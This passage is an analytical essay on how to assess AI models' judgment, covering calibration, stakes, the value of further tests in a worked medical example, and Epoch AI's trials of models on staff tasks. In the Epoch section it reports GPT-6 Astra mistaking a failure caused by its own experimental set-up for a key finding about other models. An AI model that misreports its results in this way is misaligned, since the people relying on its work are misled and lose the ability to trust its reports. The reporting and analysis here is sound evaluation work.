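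### Judging a model by its decisions

Doctor B's better probabilities help patients only because Doctor B acts on them. A model that answers when its stated confidence is below the threshold for answering, as GPT-5-nano did in RiskEval, has made a bad choice by its own estimate, even if that estimate is well calibrated. This is the main reason to look for evidence of good judgment in a model's decisions.

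Decisions are hard to interpret, though, because they also depend on values and habits. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical model that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. The model may be overconfident in its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. A developer needs to know which, because better probabilities would fix only the overconfidence.

The influence of values is a nuisance for a researcher trying to measure belief, but it is less of a problem for someone assessing judgment, since weighing harms sensibly is part of choosing well. Johnson and colleagues note that most theories of wisdom include concern for other people. A doctor who estimates every risk exactly but doesn't mind missing an illness has poor judgment. Assessing this is difficult because there is no answer key for how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary treatment.

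A bigger worry is that a model can look sensible out of habit. A model that always answers will do so on any test with small penalties for errors, and will look reckless only when the penalties rise. A good decision can also come from luck or poor reasoning, so Johnson and colleagues want evaluators to assess the reasoning as well as the result. That is difficult in practice because, as they also report, models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer.

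### What known answers leave out

A sceptic could reject all three measures because researchers score them mostly on questions with known answers. Forecasting partly avoids this objection, since nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast. But a person has still chosen the question, listed the possible outcomes and decided what will count as "yes", and in real work deciding what to ask is often the hard part. When the difficulty is a conflict of values, no later event will show that a choice was right.

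The scores are still relevant, although the objection is right about what they leave out. If a model can't tell its right trivia answers from its wrong ones, there is little reason to trust its confidence on problems that nobody can check. Poor discrimination is therefore stronger evidence of bad judgment than good discrimination is of good judgment. A distorted scale matters less, since some models in the coding-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues earned good profits while stating probabilities that were much too high.

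Better evidence would come from changing the conditions of a decision and checking whether the model responds to the right ones.

### Changing the stakes

Raising the stakes should change a model's choices but not its probabilities. A patient, for example, is no more likely to be ill because missing the illness would do more harm. In RiskEval, stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate, but the choices barely changed either.

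The one legitimate exception is that high stakes can justify further checking, and what the model finds may change its estimate. A fair test would hold the evidence and the amount of reasoning fixed, or record whether the extra reasoning turned up anything new.

In a related check on their medical cases, Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability with a second prompt, which told the model that it would be scored by its squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Llama 4 Scout's changed substantially more, although the patients were the same.

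### When more evidence is worth its cost

A person with good judgment doesn't look for information every time they are unsure, because some information can't change the decision. Suppose Doctor A can order a test that provides the same information as Doctor B's examination. The test is positive for 40% of patients, who have a 60% chance of illness, and negative for the rest, who have a 10% chance.

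Without the test, Doctor A treats everyone and does 0.7 units of harm per patient. With it, treating a patient who tests positive does 0.4 units of harm on average, and not treating one who tests negative also does 0.4 (a 10% chance of 4 units). The value of the test is the difference:

$$0.7 - (0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4) = 0.3$$

Doctor A should order the test only if it costs less than 0.3 units. Now suppose that Doctor A is just as uncertain, but a missed illness does 50 units of harm instead of 4. Treatment is then worthwhile above a 2% risk, so Doctor A would treat every patient whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

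The source of the doubt matters too, because a search can fill a gap in a model's knowledge but can't remove the randomness of a coin toss. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration scores treat both kinds of doubt alike, although they call for different responses.

Pal and colleagues found that most models searched somewhat more often when they were less confident. A stronger test would also vary the price of a search and whether its result could affect the answer. Because these factors matter too, a model with good judgment should sometimes search when it is fairly sure and sometimes not search even when it is very unsure.

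To value a test correctly, a model also needs its probability before the result to equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The example meets this rule, called the law of iterated expectation, because a 40% chance of moving to 60% and a 60% chance of moving to 10% average to 30%. Yamin and colleagues tested models on the rule by asking each one for a patient's risk, for the risk given each possible value of another fact, and for the probability of each value. The models' answers typically deviated from the rule by much more than those of a standard statistical method trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best.

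Models whose choices matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this check. A model could diagnose patients in line with its probabilities and still order the wrong tests.

### Unfamiliar problems

Good judgment should also carry over to problems unlike those in training, but confidence often transfers poorly. Moon's correction, for example, worked on one kind of trivia and failed on another. Meanwhile, the strongest models have quickly become better at solving unfamiliar problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a later model, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires models to explore and solve environments they haven't seen before. The model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline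 on 96% of the levels.

This is strong evidence of ability, and exploring an unknown environment well takes some judgment about what to try next. But the score doesn't show whether a model would notice that its approach was failing on a problem it couldn't solve. To measure that, researchers would have to record the model's confidence and its choices, including whether it asks for help, before it gets any feedback on how well it is doing.

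### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work closer to the problems Johnson and colleagues describe. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models by the share of requirements they met from the list that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that the organization could hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that were open-ended or called for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into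 practical experiments.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows what a calibration score can miss. While running a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A calibration test would have measured its confidence in its answer to somebody else's question, but here the model needed to ask, without being prompted, whether its own set-up had caused the strange result. Johnson and colleagues count this kind of outcome checking among the functions of metacognition.

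The problem persisted in newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

Not all of this is poor judgment. Fable 5.1 may have produced a cluttered chart in the October round because it lacked design skill. Both rounds also use a single organization's standard. The scores measure the quality of the work, so they don't show whether a model had doubts about what it handed in.

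Work of this kind could also make a known bias more harmful. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that models were more confident in quiz answers that appeared to be their own. On a quiz, this bias only inflates the confidence score, but in research it could make a model less likely to revise its draft or to ask for help as the cardiologist did.
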